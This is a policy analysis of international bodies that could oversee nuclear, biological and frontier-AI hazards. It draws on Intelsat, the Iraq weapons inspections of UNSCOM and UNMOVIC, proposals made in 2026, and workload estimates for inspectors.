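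A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would set the penalty for noncompliance. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports. Since a handful of countries control the supply, the agreement would need few active participants. A state that fell out of compliance could regain access by correcting the problem. Belfield argues that this would offer China more than the current American export controls do, because those controls give it no way to regain access.

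The two plans overlap more than their models suggest. Belfield's agency would also certify a state's national regulation before that state could buy chips, and Trager and colleagues would let their organisation monitor companies on request. Belfield describes the difference as a spectrum.

He expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. It would then have no inspectors at the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but make no advanced ones, might resent a system that divides the world as the NPT does. A chip ban punishes buyers, so it would give the agency little power over the United States, where NVIDIA designs the chips.

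Critics also object that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield replies that testing will supply the missing evidence. But tests have limits, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has warned that evaluations can't yet certify that a system is safe.

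Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless want a treaty under which a network of such institutes would audit developers and could pause a model's development if the risk were unacceptable. The IAEA has no power to stop work at a nuclear plant.

The number of companies these bodies would have to reach depends heavily on the computing threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. By Belfield's estimates, the lowest would have covered GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the highest would just have covered GPT-4, from 2023. A threshold near GPT-2's level would bring in many ordinary companies and universities, giving inspectors a problem closer to that of overseeing dispersed biological laboratories.

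### Giving companies a vote

Companies have occasionally participated in international bodies. Intelsat was founded in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members were governments, and each designated an operator to invest in the system and use it. Most were state telephone authorities, but the United States designated Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose in 1962. Telephone companies such as AT&T bought half of Comsat's shares, and the public bought the rest.

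At first Comsat held 61% of the investment and could block any important decision. Other countries objected, and a new agreement took effect in 1973. It tied each operator's share of the investment to how much it used the satellites. The votes of the operator's governor on the board matched that share, up to 40%, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors. A major decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes.

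Suppose an AI consortium adopted these rules with ten governors. An American operator provides 49% of the investment, a British one 12%, a Japanese one 11% and seven others 4% each. The American vote falls to 40%, and the nine points of excess give each of the others one more:

40 + 13 + 12 + (7 × 5) = 100

The three largest operators have 65% of the vote, just short of two-thirds. Adding one small operator gives them 70% and the necessary four governors. The nine operators other than the American one have 60%, but any seven of them can pass a decision under the second rule. The American operator therefore needs three allies to block a decision, although it provides almost half the money.

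In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggested Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. They argued that Intelsat had served both the United States and its allies better than an American system would have. Belfield's paper includes a related idea for a joint project in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out the largest training runs.

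One obstacle is that Intelsat had a single operator per country, while the United States has several leading AI developers that compete fiercely. Congress could create a new Comsat for them to own jointly, but the original Comsat was founded before there was a commercial satellite industry, so it had no established rivals to absorb. Today's AI developers already have products, investors and billions of dollars in revenue.

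Intelsat also ran satellites and did not inspect anyone. A similar consortium that trained AI models would have to judge the safety of its own work, and the operators that had invested the most would have the most votes on whether to delay a release. Trager and colleagues describe a different way to give companies a say, used by the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber. The council divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so business interests have no more than about a third of the votes, however much money they have.

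Finally, Intelsat depended on American support. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their own communications satellite in the 1970s, the United States agreed to provide the rocket only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. In 1984 President Reagan decided to allow private American competitors, which ended Intelsat's near-monopoly. Its members privatised it in 2001.

| | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Inspection agency (Belfield) | Operators' consortium (Intelsat from 1973) |
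|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States | States, probably US allies | States, each with a designated operator |
| Inspection target | National regulation | Developers and data centres | None |
| Funding | Not settled | Not settled | Operators' investment |
| Sanction | Loss of export markets and of chip imports | Loss of advanced chips | Suspension or expulsion |

Assessed contributions would be the obvious way to pay for the first two, since both the IAEA and ICAO use them. The International Maritime Organization, another model for certification, charges its members mainly by the tonnage of the ships registered under their flags. An AI body could similarly charge states by the computing power in their territory. But the United States and China have most of that computing power, so they would owe most of the budget, and both already pay the IAEA late.

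### What governments asked for in 2026

Governments are at a much earlier stage than the researchers. In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reports that Guterres called for a global system of governance at its opening.

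On 22 September, the Dutch government published the most specific request, a call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories want companies to test every frontier model before release, and qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to agree on common standards and tell each other about serious incidents.

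The leaders also asked UN members to consider a new international body. It would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passed agreed capability thresholds. Verification would go well beyond the discussions that the UN now hosts.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. They include the home governments of all the leading developers, and even France, where Mistral is based, although the Commission did sign. Britain's absence may not mean that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, opposes the idea, because he said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's coming presidency of the G20.

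In November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks, and said that international oversight was needed to keep humans in control (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

A year could be long enough. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in late 1944. But they met at the invitation of President Roosevelt, whose country had the world's largest aircraft industry, and the US government has not issued a similar invitation for AI.

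### Grossi's objection

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA and a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general, doubts that the world can govern AI as a whole. In July he told a Russian news agency that algorithms are too complex for anyone to put everything happening in Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria. Grossi came second in a recent Security Council straw poll, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026), although analysts think China and Russia are unlikely to support him.

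Grossi was more hopeful about companies. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) quotes him as saying it is very important to work with those at the forefront of technology, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, to have certain minimum guarantees.

The comparison is useful but easy to misread. The IAEA has no safeguards agreement with Rosatom, though it needs the company's cooperation on practical matters, above all at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces seized in 2022. Grossi has met Rosatom's chief executive repeatedly to discuss safety there, and IAEA experts have been stationed at the plant since that September. But Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, so a promise from its management carries some of the government's authority. OpenAI can't make promises for the US government, which could overrule it, as it overruled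 Anthropic in June.

Grossi's first point has support from people who want more regulation than he does. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions instead of a single AI agency, because the problems, the parties and their politics differ too much. Some of these institutions would admit only states, while others would give companies and civil society groups formal membership. The paper acknowledges that dissatisfied countries could then choose whichever forum suits them. This has arguably begun, since on 2 July, days before the UN meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum led by the United States in an article that did not mention the UN.

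### Starting without the United States and China

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who had both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, responded to Altman by proposing an agency that could start without the United States or China. They want willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies to begin, and the two powers to join later. Companies would have a say in the agency but would not control it. The agency would gather evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build up their own regulators, but it would not license every model.

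Much of that work requires no power over anyone. Developers might even welcome common tests, which would spare them from giving a dozen countries slightly different information about the same model. But the coalition is smaller than Chesterman and Hall hoped. Among their suggested founders, Germany and Singapore signed the September call, while Britain, France, India and Japan did not.

Verifying compliance is harder, because it requires access that a developer may not want to give. The coalition's strongest leverage is access to its market. EU law already lets the Commission demand access to a model, and other members could make a good report from the new agency a condition of sale. Such a condition would do little about models that a company uses only internally. A ban on the best American models would also hurt the countries that imposed it, because their businesses and public services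 use them.

The United States could also cut off that access itself. In August the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Europeans had no say in the June shutdown of Anthropic's models and no right to appeal it. The order behind that shutdown would also have cut off a foreign inspector's access.

The signatories have one stronger option, though they are very unlikely to use it: the Netherlands could threaten to restrict ASML's exports of chipmaking machines until American developers accepted inspection. The machines contain important American parts, so the United States also has control over their export. Belfield also thinks that supplier countries take part in the current chip controls partly because they are American allies, and the same alliance would make them reluctant to use those controls against the United States.

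Past institutions have managed without one of the leading powers. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, and it set up a rival to Intelsat instead of joining. But both organisations included the United States, with its aircraft industry and rockets, from the start. An AI agency that began with the September signatories would include neither of the two leading countries in AI.

The agency might still make a wider agreement easier. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start alone and expand, and that having this alternative might encourage others to negotiate. If an accident changed the US government's position, the agency would already have standards and trained staff. Until then, its inspectors could enter a laboratory in San Francisco only if the company invited them and the US government did not object.

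## The joint weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991–2007

After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors had the right to enter any building in Iraq without notice or the government's consent. They looked for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles during the same years, often using the same aircraft and offices. Their work is the closest precedent for a single inspection effort covering several hazards.

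### Two inspectorates for one country

The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms, in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, divided the inspections between two bodies. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would find Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and oversee their destruction. The IAEA would do the same for the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had to assist the agency and could send it to sites that Iraq had not declared.

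The resolution does not explain why the nuclear work stayed separate, but the likely reason is that the IAEA already had inspectors and a safeguards agreement with Iraq, although Iraq had hidden its bomb project from the inspectors. The Council had no existing inspectorate for the other weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention had none, governments were still negotiating the chemical treaty, and there was no international system for verifying limits on missiles, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. Iraq would also still be bound by the NPT after any special commission had left.

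Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, calls the split in responsibility for nuclear inspections a flaw. The IAEA led the nuclear teams and evaluated their findings, while UNSCOM helped choose the sites and recruited experts in bomb design. This overlap caused turf battles between the two organisations, though the inspectors generally got on well. Tucker, who had been an UNSCOM inspector and so was not a neutral judge, would have put UNSCOM in charge of everything, with the IAEA as its adviser.

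UNSCOM and the IAEA could cooperate well in a crisis. In June 1991 an IAEA team saw trucks carrying calutrons, giant electromagnets for enriching uranium. Iraq kept the team out of the barracks where the trucks had gone, and by the time the inspectors got in, the trucks had left. UNSCOM's headquarters in New York tracked the trucks with American satellite intelligence and passed their new location to the team. The inspectors caught up with them at another base, where Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. When the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it left the nuclear work with the IAEA.

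Specialists within UNSCOM also missed evidence, and the commission kept a separate database for each type of weapon. In October 1991 its chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realising that Iraq had made them for biological weapons. The bombs had black stripes, and some had an unusual internal coating, but the inspectors did not yet know what these meant. UNMOVIC later put different specialists in the same teams and all the records in one database. Mistakes like this are the best argument for joint inspections in the Iraq case, because the same munitions and military factories served several of the country's weapons programmes.

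### The biological programme that site visits missed

In April 1991 Iraq falsely declared that it had no biological weapons programme. It had done much of its work on these weapons in nominally civilian facilities, as the Soviet Union had with Biopreparat. Its main production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, ostensibly made animal feed. A vaccine factory at Al Dawrah had produced botulinum toxin, and an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah had produced aflatoxin, a fungal poison.

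Inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991. They noticed air defences, bunker-like buildings and a weak commercial case for the plant. But a laboratory found no biological agents in their samples, and the plant's safety features looked too poor for anyone to risk growing anthrax there, though Iraq had done so. Inspectors also saw that the Al Dawrah factory could make biological agents, but they considered it legitimate until 1995. According to UNMOVIC, none of the sites that inspectors visited because of intelligence from governments turned out to belong to the biological programme.

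Iraq's purchases of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, exposed its biological weapons program. Inspectors found some of the original packaging and identified the supplier, which told them what it had sold. The United Nations (1995) reported that an Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was almost two centuries' supply, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years. The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because the media spoil quickly once opened.

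Inspectors could account for only about 22 tonnes. Iraq said that the other 17 had gone to hospitals and been lost in riots after the war. It produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

In July 1995 Iraq finally admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with these agents, and that it had also produced agents at Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah. Iraq had originally declared a small research programme of ten people, but Tucker writes that UNSCOM eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

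### What a state's purchases can reveal

Tracing purchases let inspectors find a large discrepancy without visiting every laboratory in Iraq. More than 200 foreign suppliers had sold important goods to the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks had handled the payments. Iraq could not destroy the records held by these suppliers and banks, even if it destroyed its own.

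The growth media showed that Iraq had probably grown bacteria on a large scale, but not that it had filled bombs or that a vaccine factory had taken part. Foreign sales records would not have revealed where Al Hakam got its fermenters either. Suppliers had failed to get export licences for the large fermenters Iraq wanted, so Iraq moved equipment to Al Hakam from a veterinary vaccine plant and another civilian site. Inspectors also began tracing the growth media's supplier from packaging they had found in Iraq. Purchase records helped them decide what to ask and where to look, but they still had to visit sites in Iraq.

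The method also depends on cooperation from suppliers and their governments. Some governments refused to say what their companies had sold, and in January 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for answers from several, according to the United Nations (1999). Iraq's purchases were unusually easy to trace because it imported most of its equipment and growth media. A country with a large biotechnology industry could buy them at home.

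From 1996 both Iraq and the exporting countries had to notify a joint UNSCOM–IAEA unit of sales of dual-use goods. Inspectors could compare the two reports and check how Iraq used the goods. Some Iraqi buyers got around the notification requirement by using private traders, whom Iraq called the "local market". Between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country, Iraq imported at least 380 engines for a missile that inspectors later ruled illegal. UNMOVIC concluded that export controls, notifications and on-site checks were all needed.

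### Inspectors on loan

UNSCOM had to start work within weeks, and the UN had few people who knew how to take apart a nerve gas shell. Governments lent it experts, often from national weapons laboratories, and kept paying their salaries. In 1998 UNSCOM's New York office had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them on loan. Most of the inspectors at its Baghdad centre were also on loan. Governments also supplied aircraft, laboratories and secure communications.

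Everyone on an inspection team had instructions to take no orders from any government. Tucker thought many were still influenced by their countries' interests, if only unconsciously. UNMOVIC later acknowledged that UNSCOM had sometimes had difficulty showing that staff on loan to it answered to no one else.

With UNSCOM's agreement, the United States provided equipment to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services, which guarded both the hidden weapons and Saddam Hussein. American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

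In March 1999 The Washington Post reported another operation, which UNSCOM had not approved, in which American technicians installing its remote cameras hid antennas in the equipment to listen to Iraqi military commanders. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who acknowledged intelligence gathering but said it all supported UNSCOM's work. He would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and UNSCOM's current and former chairmen all denied knowing about the operation.

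Iraq had spies in UNSCOM too. Tucker cites a German press report that Kamel, when he met UNSCOM's chairman after defecting, recognised the chairman's interpreter as one of his own agents.

The United States had thus captured part of an international inspectorate by lending it staff and equipment. Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors had left before the December air strikes, so the spying reports did not end the inspections. But the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Russia called for its abolition, and a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible.

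### UN employees, paid for with Iraqi oil

The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999. Its chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA until 1997.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments | Nearly all UN employees |
| Equipment | Mostly provided by governments | Mostly bought by the UN |
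| Intelligence | Some American intelligence work ran through its own operations | Governments could give it information but get none back |
| Samples | Sometimes tested by one national laboratory, with none for Iraq | At least two laboratories, with a portion for Iraq |
| Money | Frozen Iraqi assets and donations, then 0.8% of oil sales | 0.8% of oil sales, then the money left over |

The oil money came before the new staffing rules. In 1991 the Council made Iraq liable for the full cost of the inspections, but the frozen Iraqi assets available were not enough, and UNSCOM spent much of its time asking governments for help. From late 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, and set aside 0.8% of the proceeds for UNSCOM and the IAEA's work in Iraq. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the programme, so this share came to roughly $500 million.

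The American eavesdropping took place between 1996 and 1998, so it continued after UNSCOM had a secure income. That income alone did not protect UNSCOM while governments still provided its staff and equipment.

UNMOVIC's staffing rules seem to have worked better, although they were tested only briefly. Its inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. By the end of February it had more than 200 staff there, and 75 professionals of 30 nationalities at headquarters. Nobody has shown that a government ran a similar spying operation from inside UNMOVIC. But it still relied on governments for intelligence and surveillance aircraft, and it later said that it needed more expertise in specific weapons. It may have lacked that expertise because it borrowed fewer people from weapons laboratories.

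UNMOVIC's findings suited neither Iraq nor the United States. In February 2003 it ruled that Iraq's Al Samoud-2 missile was illegal, but it found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its biological programme. After the invasion, an American-led search team also failed to find the stockpiles that Washington had cited to justify the war. UN contracts probably helped to keep UNMOVIC's findings independent, but the United States did not have to wait for those findings before invading.

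The oil money was more reliable than the member contributions that fund the IAEA and OPCW, since no member could cause a crisis by paying late. But it was a percentage of oil sales and didn't depend on the inspectors' work, so it kept arriving while they were shut out of Iraq. After the invasion, Iraq's new government objected that UNMOVIC was irrelevant and cost the country $12 million a year, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The government wanted back about $400 million in oil revenue still in a UN account. Its ambassador told The Washington Times (2005) that Iraq needed every dollar to rebuild.

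### The standing unit that was never created

By March 2006 UNMOVIC had trained 381 people, and more than 300 outside its staff were available for future missions. In June an independent commission on weapons of mass destruction, set up by the Swedish government and chaired by Blix, proposed that the Security Council keep this kind of capacity by creating a small permanent unit of technical experts. The unit would advise the Council and, at the request of the Council or the secretary-general, organise inspections anywhere in the world, using a list of trained inspectors. It would have been most useful for biological weapons and missiles, which still had no inspectorate.

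The Security Council instead closed UNMOVIC on 29 June 2007, by 14 votes to none. Russia abstained because the inspectors had never formally certified that Iraq was free of banned weapons. The main reason for the closure was that UNMOVIC's mandate covered only Iraq, where it had nothing left to do. The United States and Britain sponsored the resolution, and Iraq wanted its unspent money back.

A permanent unit would have needed a new mandate and new funding, since no other country would have paid for it with oil revenue, as Iraq had. When the UN investigated chemical attacks in Syria in 2013, it had to assemble a team with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization.

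### One defeated state

Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war. The ceasefire took effect only once Iraq agreed to Resolution 687, and the ban on its oil exports was to remain until it had disarmed. Even then, Iraq often complied only under threat of force. In July 1992 it kept inspectors out of the Agriculture Ministry for 17 days, until the Security Council threatened military action. Tucker points out that no negotiated agreement could allow inspections as intrusive as these.

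One government also controlled everything the inspectors were looking for. It owned the weapons factories and could order civilian plants to admit inspectors. The private companies that mattered were foreign suppliers, which UNSCOM had no power to inspect or force to answer questions.

The pressure on Iraq weakened when the Security Council's permanent members stopped agreeing. By early 1999 the United States and Britain wanted to keep sanctions until Iraq was fully disarmed, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. Inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years. Any of those five governments could have vetoed similar inspections of its own territory.

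## One institution for all three kinds of holder

UN inspectors could search Iraq for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together because one defeated government controlled all the sites. A permanent institution for nuclear, biological and AI oversight would have to oversee governments that had not lost a war, thousands of laboratories and a few very rich companies. The table compares how earlier institutions and proposals dealt with the holders they covered. The last column is a judgement about who could most easily use each one for their own interests, whether or not anyone has.

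| Case | Holder | Member | Inspection target | Payer | Likeliest captor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Governments and nuclear companies | States | Declared nuclear material and sites | Member states | States that pay the most |
| Euratom | Nuclear operators | EU states | Operators | EU taxpayers | Governments with large nuclear industries |
| INPO and WANO | Nuclear operators | Operators | Plants and their staff | Operators | Operators |
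| OPCW | Governments and chemical companies | States | Declared plants and weapons sites | Member states, and owners of weapons | States with large chemical industries |
| Biological protocol of 2001 | Governments and laboratories | States | Declared laboratories and plants | Member states | Governments with secret biodefence work |
| DNA screening | Laboratories | DNA suppliers | Orders and customers | Suppliers and donors | Large suppliers |
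| EU AI Office | AI developers | EU states | Developers' models and documents | EU taxpayers | Developers |
| US oversight of AI | AI developers | None | Models, mostly by consent | Taxpayers and developers | Developers or the president |
| Proposed AI bodies | AI developers | Mostly states | National regulators or developers | Not settled | The United States |
| UN inspectors in Iraq | Iraqi government | None | Any site in Iraq | Mostly Iraq | Governments that lent staff |

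The party most likely to capture one of these institutions is often one of its funders. Iraq is the clearest exception, since it paid for most of the work and had no say. None of these bodies regularly visits thousands of small holders. The OPCW comes closest, but it reaches most of its 5,072 plants only once in several decades.

### Proposals for all-hazards bodies

Most people who have proposed a body for several catastrophic hazards wanted it to study them. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, surveys pandemics, nuclear winter, failing infrastructure and armed conflict together. A UN office can repeat such a survey without a new treaty, but it has no right to enter a laboratory.

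The report *Future Proof* suggested a global treaty on risks to humanity's future. According to Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), the treaty could at least raise the profile of extreme risks.

In *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, published in The Regulatory Review, Regulatory Institute founder Manfred Kohler proposes a treaty with penalties. A panel would decide by qualified majority which existential risks are urgent. Each member would have to counter those risks on its own territory, and ask for help if it couldn't. Other members could take any lawful action to compel a member that refused. Kohler also wants trade and other agreements to include a clause letting governments suspend their obligations to a state that refused. A major power could start adding the clause without waiting for others, by insisting on it whenever it renegotiated an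 agreement.

Kohler's plan has no inspectorate, so governments would have to rely on their own intelligence services to decide who deserved punishment. The Security Council's vote on Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine suggests that such intelligence might do little to settle disputes.

*World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks* (2018), an open submission published by the Global Challenges Foundation, has the broadest mandate. It describes a new intergovernmental organisation that would analyse, research, monitor and manage existential risks and the technologies behind them. The first three tasks need experts and a budget, but "manage" could mean anything from running workshops to closing laboratories, and governments would disagree over which meaning to adopt.

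Other plans start with one hazard. *Harnessing AI*, a campaign proposal, would create a single organisation with three agencies for AI and use it as a model for other dangerous technologies. In biology, Kazakhstan (2024) proposed an international agency that would verify compliance without undue intrusion or any harm to members' economic development. Some governments once suggested that the OPCW supervise the biological convention, which would have made one body responsible for both chemical and biological weapons.

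There is also little research on the question. According to *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, only a handful of studies have examined whether the UN or existing international law is fit to deal with global catastrophic risks. Anyone designing a combined inspectorate therefore has to draw on more general work on institutions.

### The case for one body and the case for several

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that governments design institutions deliberately to solve particular problems. Their 16 conjectures link an institution's membership, scope, centralisation, voting rules and flexibility to the problems it faces. One of those problems is the number of parties, in which they include inequality between the parties.

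Nine governments have nuclear weapons, thousands of laboratories have dangerous pathogens, and five to ten developers build frontier AI. Counting states instead of these holders makes nuclear and biological hazards look alike, because nearly every state has joined both the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention.

Koremenos and colleagues expect institutions to become more centralised as the number of parties grows, because a central office saves the parties from having to deal with each other in pairs. Biology has by far the most holders, yet its convention has a staff of four. The conjecture applies only when other things are equal, but in biology the purpose of the work was hard to verify, and both drug companies and biodefence programmes had secrets to protect.

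The theory also supplies the best argument for covering several hazards in one agreement. When governments want different things, a wider agreement gives them more to trade. The NPT offered civil nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. Under a combined treaty, a country without AI developers might accept laboratory visits in return for access to AI models. Members could also punish a violation involving one hazard with a penalty involving another, so that a government caught making germ weapons would lose its supply of advanced chips.

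*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) considers a central body for AI alone, but much of its reasoning also applies to one that covers nuclear programs and life-science labs too. A central body avoids duplicate offices, and a poor country can send one delegation instead of three. It can also stop institutions from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, for example, long encouraged replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Similarly, a separate AI agency might discover that a model helps people design pathogens but have no contact with the companies that sell DNA.

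Biology would probably gain the most from a merger. The Biological Weapons Convention would get lawyers, secure computers and a director known to heads of government, none of which it can afford on its budget of $2 million a year.

The links between issues that make a combined agreement attractive can also cause it to fail. Koremenos and colleagues warn that every added issue requires more bargaining and gives some party another chance to hold up the deal for extra benefits. If one part fails, the rest may fail too. In combined talks, a government unhappy about export controls on laboratory equipment could block AI inspections until those controls were changed.

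Large negotiations are also slow. Cihon and colleagues point out that 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, whereas 125 parties took 91 months in the trade round that began in 1986. The later round covered much more than tariffs, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of parties. But an amendment that IAEA members approved in 1999, to enlarge the Board of Governors from 35 seats to 43, still has not taken effect because too few governments have ratified it. Merging the IAEA with two other bodies would be a far bigger change.

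A scandal in a combined inspectorate could also damage work on all three hazards. If American technicians had hidden their antennas in its cameras, governments might have shut out its biologists and AI testers too. Separate bodies would do as much harm only if they all failed at the same time.

Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, objects even to a single agency for AI. He argues that a few governments dominate nuclear technology while many private actors develop AI, so an inspectorate designed for nuclear technology would suit AI badly. He would instead have each existing UN body deal with AI in its own field. That would be quicker than founding an agency, but nobody would be in charge of a frontier model that was dangerous in several fields at once.

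Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be worth having if it covers a coherent set of issues, but that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. The methods for measuring uranium, pathogens and AI models have little in common. Negotiating access to sites and protecting their secrets are more similar across the three fields, so a combined body is easier to justify for those tasks than for measurement.

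### Who would be a member?

The simplest combined institution would admit only states, like the IAEA and the OPCW. Each government would answer for its own laboratories and companies, and the treaty would remain in force when a company went bankrupt or changed owners. But a membership that suits one hazard may not suit another. Dangerous pathogens can turn up in any country with a hospital, so rules for biology need nearly every country to join. Rules for frontier AI could achieve most of their purpose if the United States, China and the main chip-supplying countries joined.

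Koremenos and colleagues expect strict agreements to have fewer members when cheating is tempting. They also expect institutions to admit more members when governments disagree about who gets the benefits, since a larger group has more ways to balance gains and losses. AI has both problems, and Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that one membership rule can't solve both.

Giving companies seats in an international AI body would include developers in its decisions. Each country sends four delegates to the International Labour Organization, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each votes separately. This works partly because every country has employers and workers. Only a few countries have frontier AI developers, so company seats would mostly add American and Chinese votes.

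In a combined body, companies would also vote on matters that have nothing to do with them. If five companies joined the IAEA's 35-member Board, they would hold 12.5% of the votes, and Google could help decide whether to report Iran to the Security Council. Laboratories would be harder to seat because no one speaks for them all, as the split between drug companies and scientists over the 2001 protocol showed.

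A separate chamber for each hazard would avoid most of this. Only states would sit in the nuclear and biological chambers, with DNA suppliers and laboratory associations advising the biological one. The AI chamber could reserve seats for the states with the leading developers and chipmakers, fill its other state seats by regional election, and give companies a minority of the votes on technical standards. Companies would have no vote on whether a company had broken the rules. All the states would meet to choose a director and divide the shared costs.

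Chambers would give one body the variety of memberships that the Carnegie Endowment expects from separate AI institutions. They would also give the United States and China, which would sit in all three, a new place to trade concessions. China might drop a complaint about American biodefence, for example, if the United States ignored a Chinese developer's missing test results. Deals that span different hazards are useful while governments are writing the rules, but they would make the institution's judgements about who had broken those rules unreliable. To make such deals harder, each chamber should receive its inspectors' findings directly and publish its votes on compliance.

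### Three different inspection jobs

A rough estimate of the fieldwork for each hazard comes from a simple formula:

inspector-days a year = sites × visits per site a year × inspector-days per visit

The nuclear figures are based on actual inspections. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear facilities and other locations in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If each of the agency's roughly 3,000 verification activities that year was one visit, and each calendar day was one day of one inspector's time, then about 1,300 places received an average of 2.3 visits each, and the average visit took 4.7 inspector-days.

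For biology, the answer depends on which sites inspectors would visit. For laboratories, the estimate assumes two-day visits by four inspectors, as in the 2001 protocol. It uses the 2023 count of 51 maximum-containment laboratories and a placeholder of 5,000 for BSL-3 laboratories, whose number is unknown. For DNA suppliers, of which there are about 700, it assumes two people would visit each one for two days a year.

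Inspectors could check governments instead of laboratories. Koremenos and colleagues describe a similar arrangement under the OECD's convention against bribery, in which central inspections make sure states police their own firms. The estimate is based on five auditors spending ten days with each of 190 national regulators once every five years.

For AI, the estimate assumes ten frontier developers that each release four major models a year, with ten testers working on each model for 30 days. It also assumes that teams of four spend two days at each of the ten largest data centres every quarter.

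| Task | Sites | Visits per site a year | Inspector-days per visit | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | 1,300 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 14,000 |
| Maximum-containment laboratories | 51 | 1 | 8 | 400 |
| BSL-3 laboratories | 5,000 | 1 | 8 | 40,000 |
| DNA suppliers | 700 | 1 | 4 | 2,800 |
| National biosafety regulators | 190 | 0.2 | 50 | 1,900 |
| Frontier AI models | 10 | 4 | 300 | 12,000 |
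| Largest data centres | 10 | 4 | 8 | 320 |

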